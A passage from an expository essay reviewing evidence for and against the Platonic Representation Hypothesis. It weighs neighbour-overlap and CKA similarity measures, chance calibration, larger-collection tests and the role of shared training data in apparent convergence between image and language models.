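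To compute the similarity score, the researchers averaged the vectors a language model produces for each piece of a caption, layer by layer. Using only the last piece, where the model makes its next prediction, showed no strong similarity. They also trimmed extreme values. Since nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score, which can only push the result upwards.

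The researchers ranked the language models by how well they predicted text, measured in bits per byte, the number of bits needed to store each byte of text when it is compressed using the model's predictions. Better language models were more similar to the image models, and the relationship was roughly a straight line. Better image models were also more similar to the language models. CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, was more similar to the language models than image models trained without captions were, but the similarity fell after CLIP was trained further to name the objects in photographs.

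In a related comparison that included newer language models, the language models most similar to DINOv2, an image model trained without labels or captions, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This link would be surprising unless similarity to an image model and skill at arithmetic both reflected some more general ability. That ability might be a better model of the world, as the hypothesis holds, or it might be some other effect of larger networks and more data.

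The trend depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They then chose neighbour overlap, arguing that CKA is too strict because the exact similarity a model assigns to an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. When they varied the number of neighbours in a hybrid of the two measures, the trend was clear for small numbers but became inconclusive as the number approached the size of the whole set.

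"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a sensible reason for comparing nearest neighbours. It also suits the question about conceptual schemes, because sorting things into kinds depends more on which things resemble each other than on how far apart unlike things are. But the paper adopted this measure after CKA showed little convergence. Its finding is therefore that neighbourhoods become more similar as models improve, and this does not extend to the whole similarity structure, which is the subject of its PMI proof.

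### Is 0.16 strong or weak?

The scores rose with capability, but only to 0.16 out of a possible 1. At that score, a picture and its caption shared on average between one and two of their ten neighbours. Random selection would give a score of 10/1,023, or just under 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong similarity, with noise accounting for the rest of the gap, or poor similarity with "major differences left to explain".

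The score of 0.16 may understate the similarity. It is about sixteen times the chance level. An item's tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours may be almost equally close, so a tiny difference between two models can swap them and lower the score. The score may also be lower because of what captions leave out, as the test with longer captions suggested.

But a score of 0.16 alone can't rule out that the models agree on broad topics and on nothing finer. Suppose the 1,024 pairs fell into 16 topics of 64 pairs each, such as birds, churches and ships. If two models agreed perfectly about the topics, but each model's ten neighbours for an item were drawn at random from the other 63 items in its topic, their expected overlap would be 10/63, or about 0.16. Real models presumably agree less than perfectly about topics and more than chance within them, so this example doesn't describe the actual results.

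Such agreement would be much too little to show a shared conceptual scheme. Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers also agreed on which books were about the sky, though their theories of it differed. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested for deeper agreement by using more items and closer neighbours, and found that the overlap between image and text models shrank sharply.

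The evidence for convergence is the rise in similarity scores rather than their level. A steady rise from a low level would fit the hypothesis well if it continued, but a linear trend fitted to the scores of 2024 language models does not show where the rise will stop.

### A map of colours

The colour study described earlier shows shared structure more intuitively than a score does. Maps derived from photographs and from colour words both roughly matched the standard map of how similar colours look to people.

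For the words, Huh and colleagues used two language models, a contrastive learner and a model that had learned by filling in hidden words. The PMI proof covers only the first. Both produced a similar layout, which suggests that the shared structure does not depend on the exact training method in the proof. Huh and colleagues were building on work by Abdou and colleagues, who had found that language models' colour layouts become more like human perception as the models grow.

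Photographs contain such a map because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface under slightly different light, so similar shades often appear side by side. Text contains it too, because people use the words for similar colours in similar contexts. This is more surprising, since people don't write that orange lies between red and yellow often enough for that sentence alone to teach a model.

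The match is looser than it may sound. Before comparing the layouts, Huh and colleagues rotated, resized and if necessary flipped each one to fit the standard map as closely as possible. This fitting is legitimate because only the relations between colours matter, but after it, 20 words leave less to test than 1,024 captions do. A layout also doesn't determine where one colour ends and the next begins, which is where languages differ.

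### Translating without a dictionary

The experiments with captions required knowing in advance which caption belonged to which picture. If two similarity structures are alike enough, this should be unnecessary. One could match their items by comparing the structures alone, much as one could match two unlabelled maps of the same coast by their shape.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried this with models that turn passages of text into vectors. They took a million passages for one model and a million different passages for another, and trained a translator, vec2vec, to turn the first model's vectors into the second's. It never saw the same passage in both forms. Instead, training pushed it to meet several conditions:

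- Translated vectors should be hard to tell from the second model's real ones, according to another network trained to spot the difference.
- A vector translated there and back should return to where it started.
- Distances between passages should survive the translation.

Jha and colleagues then tested the translator on new passages from the same source. For each passage, they checked whether the translated vector was closer to the second model's own vector for that passage than to any other of 8,192 candidates. The success rate was between 82 and 100 per cent for every pair of text models. Without translation, it was about zero for models built on different base networks. When they dropped the condition about distances, the rate for one pair fell from 91 per cent to zero, and dropping the translation back to the first model had the same effect.

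Another measure of the vec2vec translations is the cosine of the angle between each translated vector and its target, which is 1 for a perfect match. The values went up to 0.92, but the rate of correct matches is better evidence than the cosine. For one pair of models, a rival method that found practically none of the right passages still reached a cosine of 0.85, against 0.87 for vec2vec.

This is much stronger evidence of a shared structure than an overlap of 0.16, but it covers a narrower case. Jha and colleagues call their claim the "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis". It is stronger in that translation should be possible without any pairs, but it applies only to networks with the same modality and training objective. When they translated to and from CLIP, which had learned partly from images, the success rate ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. On medical records, which were unlike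 vec2vec's training passages, it ranged from 1 to 60 per cent for text models with different base networks.

The test shows that the models' vectors correspond well enough to identify a passage out of 8,192. It doesn't quite refute incommensurability between these models, because it would not detect the local mismatches that Kuhn had in mind. A translator that mapped Kuhn's sentence about the cat on the mat to the nearest French one would still pick the right passage if the others were about unrelated subjects, such as tax law and football.

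### Matching pictures to words blind

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, tried the harder task of matching images to words without any examples of matched pairs. For each class, such as cats or ships, they averaged an image model's vectors over many photographs and a language model's vectors over several descriptions of that class. From these averages they computed one table of distances between the classes for images and another for words. They then searched for the pairing of classes that made the two tables agree best.

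With ten classes there are 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all. Random guessing gets 10 per cent of the classes right on average. Most of the image models did better, and the best results were 80 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 100 per cent on a related set with the same ten classes. So it may be possible to identify "cat" solely by its relations to "dog", "truck" and the other classes. Ramidi and Scharp take this as evidence that images and words share enough structure to be useful in practice.

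How an image model was trained affected its accuracy more than its size did. This supports a shared structure but gives less support to convergence, which predicts that larger models will match better. Schnaus and colleagues also ran a preliminary check on captioned photographs, and the neighbour overlap fell as they shuffled more of the captions. They report that it also falls with untrained networks, so some of the agreement between images and text does not depend on learning.

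The number of possible pairings grows so fast that exact checking soon becomes impractical, so Schnaus and colleagues wrote a faster search for larger problems. They applied it to subsets of two collections with 100 classes each, choosing the subsets in which the distances for images and words already agreed best. They could do this only because they knew the correct matches. Even so, accuracy was high mainly for subsets of fewer than 40 classes and fell as the subsets grew. They conclude that image and language models represent some classes differently, and that existing models do not allow blind matching in general.

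In most of these tests, people had already sorted the photographs into ten groups, and the search only had to find the name for each group. A relativist could reply that two systems may well agree on how ten human categories are related even if neither would have come up with those categories by itself.

One experiment partly answers this reply. Schnaus and colleagues removed the labels from the CIFAR-10 photographs, used a standard procedure to divide the image model's vectors into ten clusters, and matched the clusters to the ten class names. The best combination of models gave 51.1 per cent of the photographs the right name, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A cluster that mixes cats with dogs lowers this score even if it receives a sensible name, so the result depends on how the image model groups the photographs as well as on how the groups are related. People still supplied the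 names and the number of clusters, and had chosen photographs of ten familiar kinds of thing.

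## How much of the similarity survives stricter measurement?

The case for convergence between image and language models rests largely on one result, the rise in neighbour overlap on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. In 2026, four teams tested how far this result depends on the way Huh and colleagues measured it. They corrected the scores for chance, searched for neighbours among millions of items, required closer agreement on distances, and compared the tests with one another. Each later team disputed part of an earlier team's conclusions.

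### What unrelated models would score

A similarity score means little until we know what two unrelated models would score. For neighbour overlap, this chance level was just under 0.01 in the original experiment, however large the models were. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the chance level of CKA can be much higher and increases with the models' *width*, the number of values in each vector. It is of the order of d/n, where d is the width and n is the number of items.

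CKA has this problem because it includes the kernel's diagonal, which holds each item's inner product with itself. In a space with thousands of dimensions, vectors that point in random directions are almost at right angles to one another, so the kernel has large numbers on its diagonal and numbers near zero everywhere else. Two such kernels look alike only because every item resembles itself. For two sets of n random vectors with d numbers each, CKA averages roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, this gives 0.09 for vectors of 100 numbers, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096. The effect is smaller for real vectors, which spread less evenly over their dimensions. But the widest language model in these experiments had 8,192 numbers per vector, and CKA could rise with width even if wider models were no more alike.

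Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually report the score of the best-matching pair of layers, and the best of many noisy scores will be high partly through luck. If the noise follows a bell curve, the best of 10 independent scores lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Two networks with 24 and 40 layers have 960 pairs of layers. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect, but it still grows with depth. Since larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, both errors bias the results towards the hypothesis.

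### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues correct for both errors with *null calibration*, which measures the chance level by breaking the link between pictures and captions:

1. Compute the similarity of the two models for every pair of layers and keep the best score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one. The vectors themselves stay the same. Compute all the scores again, using the same shuffle at every layer, and keep the best.
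3. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times.
4. Put all these best scores in order, including the real one, and find the threshold τ that about 95 per cent of them do not exceed.
5. Rescale the real score:

   calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.10/0.50, or 0.20. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to all 204 pairings of 17 image models with 12 language models, using the original 1,024 pictures and captions. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the language models' ranking by ability.

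| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, ignoring the diagonal | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The raw correlation for CKA can be high even though Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with that measure, because a correlation measures how steadily a score rises, not how steeply. The calibrated correlation of 0.45 still shows some trend in ordinary CKA. The CKA of all 204 pairs also stayed above chance, so image and language models do share some global structure, but calibration removed much of the evidence that they share more of it as language models improve.

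Neighbour overlap kept its trend, and so did two related measures. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, in which the same items are near each other. They named it after Plato's student because Aristotle's *Categories* discusses relations. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models with the same distances between items must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true.

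They also argue that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They measured similarity with a version of CKA that weights each pair of items by exp(−distance²/2σ²), so that only close pairs count. With σ set to 0.1, most pairs of models scored no higher than chance.

This test seems too strict to support the conclusion. On the same pictures, Koepke and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between a picture and its nearest neighbour in the image model DINOv2 is about 0.80. For vectors of length one, that is a distance of 0.63, which the kernel gives a weight of about two billionths. The kernel therefore treats a typical picture as similar only to itself, which leaves almost no information about distances to compare.

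### From a thousand captions to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues questioned whether ten neighbours out of 1,024, about 1 per cent of the set, are local. If the set contains only one lighthouse, its nearest neighbours may be harbours and churches, and two models could agree on them just because the set contains nothing closer.

To find out, they kept the 1,024 pictures and captions but looked for their neighbours in two much larger collections, one with a million captioned pictures from Wikipedia and the other with 15 million from LAION, a dataset gathered from the web. The neighbours did get closer. In the Wikipedia collection, the average cosine between a picture and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and for captions it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

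As the neighbours improved, the two kinds of model shared fewer of them. The overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, an openly available language model, fell from 0.135 on the original set to 0.008 among 15 million items with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but it means that at most about one picture in twelve shared any of its ten neighbours with its caption. Most of the surviving matches were near-duplicates, such as two crops of one photograph.

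In one illustration, the image model matches a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are sensible, but they use different standards of similarity. A scheme pluralist would look for this kind of difference.

Any two models might disagree more when they have millions of items to choose from, so Koepke and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of models with the same modality. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59 to 62 per cent of items at every collection size up to a million. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed for 35 to 45 per cent. Over the same range, agreement between images and text fell about fiftyfold. Two sizes of one model share a training recipe, which makes agreement more likely. But agreement between DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, which don't share a recipe,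 also fell far less than agreement for any image–text pair.

Poor captions do not explain the fall either. Koepke and colleagues had Gemini, Google's AI model, write descriptions of around 500 words for the million Wikipedia pictures. With these descriptions, the overlap was higher at every collection size but still fell as the collection grew. They saw the same fall with other image and language models, and when they compared text with video and text with sound.

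The overlap stayed level when the number of neighbours, k, was kept at 1 per cent of the collection. Among a million items, stronger language models were no closer to DINOv2 than weaker ones with k = 10, but they were closer with k = 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the original experiment had measured agreement on broad categories. They say the same of the neighbourhoods in the Aristotelian hypothesis, because Gröger and colleagues used the same 1,024 items. People with different conceptual schemes, such as Ptolemaic and Copernican astronomers, could also have agreed on categories that broad.

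### More than one caption per picture

Neighbour overlap also assumes that each picture has exactly one caption, much as the PMI proof assumes one-to-one observation. Koepke and colleagues relaxed this assumption with data in which each real picture had 11 generated captions, or each text had 12 generated pictures. The overlap fell as they added captions or pictures, even though they counted any caption of the right picture as a match.

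The fall comes partly from the measure. When a text has several pictures, the nearest neighbour of one picture may be another picture of the same text, while the nearest neighbour of the text is a text about something else. Agreement stayed level when the researchers corrected for the duplicates and counted everything within a fixed radius instead of a fixed number of neighbours. So low overlap can come from how a dataset pairs its items, and this experiment doesn't show that the models disagree.

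### Does the trend continue in newer models?

Huh and colleagues found a roughly linear trend across language models available in 2024. Koepke and colleagues extended the test to 55 language models, using the original 1,024 items and ten neighbours, to see whether the trend predicted the scores of models that did better on at least one benchmark than the strongest model in the 2024 experiments.

The answer depends on how one measures ability. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 levelled off. The line predicting similarity from ability had an R² between −1.75 and −0.58, and a value below zero means it predicted worse than guessing the new models' average. Leaving out models with extra training in following instructions or reasoning did not improve the predictions. On two tests closer to predicting ordinary text, the line still predicted similarity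 to some extent, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49.

These results fit more than one explanation. Recent models may owe much of their reasoning skill to training on mathematics and code, which need not change how they represent image captions. If so, their scores on reasoning tests would be a poor guide to whether their representations of the visible world are still improving. Koepke and colleagues also held the image model fixed. They saw the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but left the joint growth of image and language models to future work. Still, the results count against the simple prediction that language models will keep getting closer to image models as they become more capable by any reasonable standard.

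### How alike are two image models?

A similarity score between an image model and a language model is easier to judge against the score between two good image models. Koepke and colleagues made this comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, again with long captions written by Gemini. They used the agreement between image models as a ceiling. Agreement between image and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of that ceiling when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent with RSA.

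The two measures differ so much because CKA depends mostly on the broadest contrasts. When the researchers kept only the three directions along which each model's vectors vary most, the RSA between an image model and a language model was 0.75. Restoring the other directions lowered it to 0.55. Restoring them barely changed the agreement between two image models or two language models, so the weaker directions were not just noise. Models of the same kind apparently arrange the finer detail similarly, but differently from models of the other kind.

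Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing information explains only part of the gap. Models also seem to organise the same information differently. Koepke and colleagues compare them to animal species that each perceive the world in their own way.

One of their results complicates the idea that models agree on broad categories and differ on detail. When they compared only photographs of the same class, such as one breed of dog, agreement between images and text reached 77 to 85 per cent of the ceiling. When they compared only the class averages, the RSA was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. Relative to the ceiling, the models agreed about as much within classes as between them, and more in either case than across all the distances at once. This makes it hard to say exactly where the disagreement lies.

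### Links without lengths

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that Gröger and colleagues therefore did not show that convergence is local. The CKA trend might have faded because CKA is global or because it uses distances.

To separate the two, they needed a global measure that ignores distances, and they chose the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. To build it, one goes through the pairs from closest to farthest and adds a link whenever it joins two groups that are not yet connected. A set of 1,024 items needs 1,023 links. The new score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, regardless of length.

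On the same 204 pairs of models, this tree overlap stayed above chance after calibration and generally rose with model size. It also followed neighbour overlap closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968. The researchers concluded that models converge globally as well as locally on which items are related.

They then reduced the credit for a shared link if the two models disagreed about its length. After putting both models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link the weight

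w = exp(−|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ)

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models. Here τ sets how strict the test is, and it has nothing to do with the threshold in null calibration. The table shows the weight of a link that is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other, and how much of the average calibrated score remained.

| τ | Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining |
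|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall was inevitable, because a smaller τ lowers the weight of every imperfect match. But the rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, both locally and globally, which is more informative. The same happened with 143 pairs of video and language models, and with another distance measure. These results are better evidence about distances than those from the narrow kernel that Gröger and colleagues used, because this test always compares links that both models share.

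The disagreement about lengths may still be fairly small. If every shared link differed in length by a tenth, about 39 per cent of the score would remain at τ = 0.1, which is what the researchers found for neighbours. The result is therefore stronger evidence against convergence on nearly exact distances than against convergence on rough ones. However, shared neighbours are by definition close together in both models, so their distances could hardly differ greatly.

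### Which tests are stricter?

By the autumn of 2026, there were three competing descriptions of what the same models share: local neighbourhoods, broad categories, and relations without distances. Shi and colleagues argue that the descriptions conflict largely because the teams applied tests of different strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. For exact agreement, some of the tests line up as follows, from strongest to weakest:

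| What two models must agree on | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Every distance | The PMI proof, for ideal learners |
| Every distance, apart from overall scale | CKA |
| The order of all the distances | RSA |
| Each item's k nearest neighbours | Neighbour overlap |

The original argument thus pairs a proof about the strictest kind of agreement, at the top of the table, with an experiment on the weakest, at the bottom. The order of all the distances determines the spanning tree, but the tree can't be ranked against shared neighbours, because two models can have the same tree and different neighbours, or the reverse. The table's ordering also holds only for exact agreement. High-dimensional random vectors can have a CKA of 0.80 with almost no neighbours in common, so two models can pass a strong test with a lenient threshold and fail a weaker test with a demanding one.

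Shi and colleagues then re-examined each of the other studies. They found that tree overlap mostly reflects the overlap of single nearest neighbours, because the link from an item to its nearest neighbour is its shortest link and so is always part of the tree. These links made up about 88 per cent of those shared by image and language models. The remaining links, which join clusters together, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they match more often in larger models. These findings explain the correlation of 0.968 and remove most of the evidence that relations converge globally.

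They point out that keeping k at 10 while enlarging the collection changes what the test measures, because the tenth neighbour moves closer and the test then depends on finer differences. When they increased a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, the median overlap between images and text fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. But scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were nearly equal when k was the same share of the set. They conclude that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale.

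This seems right as a point about measurement, but it doesn't support the claim of fine-grained convergence. On the same sets, overlap between image models fell only about 2.4-fold, while overlap between images and text fell nearly elevenfold. Overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting points hardly changed. Koepke and colleagues had themselves said that larger collections probe finer detail, and image and language models do agree less at that level.

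Shi and colleagues also tested Gröger and colleagues' suggestion that the mismatch in distances might arise because different kinds of training stretch or compress distances without changing their order. If so, a single curve should convert one model's distances into the other's. But the best such curve explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch than a straight line did. The order of distances therefore also differs between image and language models, which stretching or compression cannot explain.

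### Can calibration hide convergence?

The most consequential objection concerns the calibration of CKA. Null calibration compares the best score over all layers with the best scores after shuffling. For neighbour overlap this is harmless, because every pair of layers has the same chance level. For CKA, Shi and colleagues show that the chance level of a pair of layers is

√(p_A × p_B) / (n − 1)

where p_A and p_B are the *effective dimensions* of the two layers, roughly the number of directions over which their vectors spread. The threshold therefore tends to follow whichever layers have the most spread-out vectors, even if the two models match best somewhere else.

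In the earlier example, a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gave a calibrated score of 0.20. Suppose a larger model has a raw score of 0.70, but one of its layers spreads out enough to raise the threshold to 0.65. Its calibrated score falls to 0.05/0.35, or about 0.14, even though the chance level at the best-matching layers may not have changed.

Shi and colleagues examined four families of openly available language models. Within each family, they used a rank correlation to measure how CKA changed with model size.

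| Family | Trend with size, raw | Trend with size, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the threshold rose at least as fast as the raw score. The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score rose faster. When the researchers instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not change the trend's direction in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

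Their evidence also has weaknesses. They had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and three scores fall into any given order one time in six by chance. They had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before picking the best would not reverse the trend, but on LLaMA-1 it did. The two studies' results also differ for CKA without the diagonal. Its trend vanished when Gröger and colleagues calibrated it across all the language models, but it moved by at most 0.06 within each family that Shi and colleagues tested. Comparing across families may account for some of this difference, because families differ in more than ability.

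Even the trend in neighbour overlap, which survived calibration, can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues trimmed extreme values from the vectors before comparing them, and later studies generally did the same. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step at the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00 and the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92. This result covers only one model family at one depth, and trimming may well be the better choice, since a few extreme numbers can dominate a distance.

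### What all four studies accept

All four teams find that separately trained image and language models agree on neighbours far more often than they would by chance, and that this holds for neighbourhoods of about 1 per cent of the items. They also accept that, with the original preparation of the vectors, this broad agreement rose with the size or ability of the language models that Huh and colleagues studied.

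None of the teams reports that image and language models agree closely on distances, or on the nearest neighbours in a large collection. The evidence therefore supports, at most, convergence on broad neighbourhoods. Researchers still dispute whether the models are also slowly approaching a shared global structure, because the answer depends on which layers they compare and how they correct for chance.

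## Does shared training data explain the similarity?

Image and language models may sort things into similar broad groups because photographs and text record the same world. But the models also learned from data that people produced, selected and often put on the same websites. If that explains the similarity, a machine trained on different data might sort things differently.

### When does agreement count as evidence?

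A similar problem arises in what philosophers of science call *robustness analysis*, checking whether a result holds across several models or methods. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that we can trust a result more if several simplified models, each false in its own way, all lead to it. He wrote, "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies." The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to objects, arguing that we have good reason to believe in a thing we can detect in several independent ways, as when we both see and touch a table.

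Wimsatt also warned that the independence can be an illusion. Several mathematical models implied that natural selection between groups of animals would rarely have much effect, but they shared a simplifying assumption about how migrants mix that favoured this result. In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober turned this into a general objection to Levins. If all the models share an assumption, their agreement may reflect the assumption and not the world. Agreement is evidence of a common object only to the extent that the models could have disagreed.

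Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that two models will agree with probability 0.9 if there is only one natural conceptual scheme. If plural schemes are possible, two models with shared data might still agree with probability 0.8, because the data steer both towards the same scheme. Agreement then favours a single scheme by a *likelihood ratio* of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which should move someone from even odds to a probability of 53 per cent for the single scheme. If the models had separate data, and would agree with probability 0.2 under plural schemes, the ratio would be 4.5 and the probability would rise to 82 per cent.

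Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If n measurements have errors that correlate at r, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent measurements. As an illustration, 20 models whose results correlate at 0.8 count as 20/16.2, or about 1.2 independent ones. Even a million such models would count as no more than 1.25, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows. At a correlation of 0.2, 20 models would count as 4.2.

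Nobody has measured r for conceptual schemes, and doing so would be hard. The formula concerns shared errors, so agreement between models that are all correct should not be discounted. But agreement alone doesn't show whether the models are all correct or share the same errors.

A gain from pooling models is indirect evidence that they are independent. In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the vectors that 22 existing models produced for pictures of galaxies. The combination beat every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of how well it predicted the galaxies' physical properties and shapes, and it improved as the models' designs became more varied. Pooling 22 copies of one model would have gained nothing, so these models were at least partly independent. But pooling would also help if each model represented something that the others left out, so the result doesn't establish Smith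 and Sourav's suggestion that the models were 22 noisy views of the same structure.

### How models come to share data

Models share data most simply by training on the same files. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that complete independence of training data is "unattainable" for today's large models. For example, CLIP and its close relatives SigLIP and MetaCLIP learned from substantially overlapping sets of web images. The paper calls models "independently trained" if they differ in design, objective and how their makers selected the data.

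It also partially controls for overlap in training data in two ways. It compares image models with language models, which have few training files in common, and CLIP with a model trained only on ImageNet. The shared structure persisted in both cases. These controls make it unlikely that the models are similar merely because they were trained on the same files, but they don't rule out less direct kinds of sharing.

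Captions are the clearest example. Someone who writes a caption has usually looked at the picture, and the caption reflects how they categorize what it shows. Tests that pair pictures with captions therefore partly measure how people describe pictures.

People also choose the photographs. The makers of ImageNet searched the web for English nouns and had people check the results, so even a network that never sees the labels learns from pictures selected using words. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data of DINOv3, a large image model that uses no captions or labels. Its makers began with about 17 billion images, drawn from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, and kept 1.7 billion. Images like these can favor the same subjects as text, since people both post and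 write about birthday cakes more often than the undersides of tables.

Finally, people build the instruments. Ramidi and Scharp point out that ordinary cameras record only light visible to humans (about 380 to 780 nanometres), usually from human eye level. Image compression discards detail that people tend not to notice, and sound formats suit the range of human hearing. Even brain scanners record the signals that scientists consider relevant. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the apparently universal structure may instead reflect how one evolved intelligence, the human brain, organises whatever it takes in.

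### Agreement about dragons

Ramidi and Scharp extend their example of the word "dragon" to pictures. Image models place pictures of dragons near pictures of serpents and monsters, much as language models place the words. An image model and a language model could therefore match on dragons in every test of neighbour overlap, even though dragons don't exist. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that the shared structure can't depend on the things it seems to be about. They add that the framework of Huh and colleagues, in which images and words are observations of events, can't model this case.

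This last claim seems too strong. Some of the structure comes from real animals, since dragons have the scales of reptiles and often the wings of bats. Painting a dragon or telling a story about one is also an event in the world, and a defender of the framework could count it as one. But if such events count, then the "reality" that models share includes what people imagine, and people with other stories would have given "dragon" different neighbours. In Chinese tradition, the creature that English speakers call a dragon brings rain and good fortune and is not much like a monster.

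The dragon case shows that a similarity score doesn't distinguish agreement based on facts from agreement based on stories. Agreement about cats may still reflect the world, because people who hand down stories faithfully can also hand down facts.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that the world plays a part in the similarity. They quote the philosopher and computer scientist Anders Søgaard, who argues that words used together tend to refer to things that people experience together, such as mountains, trails and camping. In their own example, two people look at a dog, and one photographs it while the other describes it. The photograph and the description are similar in structure because both trace back to the dog, through two people who chose to attend to it.

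They also have a wider worry that all the available data come from one planet, with its own gravity, light, air and living things. A structure might therefore be universal on Earth but not shared by an alien intelligence. This matters for scheme pluralism, which is a claim about what schemes there could be. It matters less for the machines that people are likely to build, since they will face the same gravity and light as we do. For those machines, the human selection of data is the more serious problem, because someone could build a machine that learns from data humans didn't select.

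### Changing the training data

If models were alike because they were trained on the same documents, models trained on different documents should be less alike. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with 40 small language models of identical design. Some were trained only on English, and the others on English plus one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, Persian or Ukrainian.

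To compare an English-only model with a bilingual one, the researchers rotated the English-only model's vectors to match the bilingual model's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. "Wedding dress" might lie closer to red in one model than in the other. Any two training runs differ a little, so they subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models that differed only in their random starting values. The table gives the median remaining disagreement across the eight languages.

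| What the two models had in common | Same English documents | Separate English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of English training | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total amount of training | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Training the models on separate English documents did not consistently make them less alike. The second language, however, had an effect in all 32 comparisons, though the margins of error for some languages were wide. The kind of data seems to have mattered more than whether the models were trained on the same texts.

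A bilingual model has either trained for longer than the English-only model or seen less English, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the second language. But the amount of training can't easily explain why different second languages moved some concepts towards opposite ends of the same contrast. The models were tiny by current standards. Most of the concepts came from areas where cultures differ, such as religion, food and dress, and concepts such as "cat" and "truck" might move less. A shift along a contrast is also a smaller difference than a new way of dividing things into kinds.

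Shared data do not guarantee similar representations either. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes image classifiers that learned from the same photographs and performed similarly well, but had very different representations because the clusters for some classes had swapped places. Each classifier had to represent an image with only two numbers, far fewer than usual. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of small networks were first trained differently and then went through a long common phase. After 10,000 updates in that phase, both kinds of network classified about 98.5 per cent of the test items correctly, but their representations still showed measurable traces of their earlier training.

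These results bear on the calculation above. A sceptic who sets the probability of agreement at 0.8, given shared data and plural schemes, assumes that shared data would produce agreement even if the models had different conceptual schemes. Networks of ordinary size may well behave that way, but the assumption needs evidence. A lower probability would make the agreement between models stronger evidence against plural schemes.

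Some researchers have varied the training images instead of the language. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites a study by Lenc and Vedaldi as evidence that networks trained on ImageNet and on Places-365 learn similar representations. But both datasets consist of photographs that people took. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained on different datasets were similar only in their early layers.

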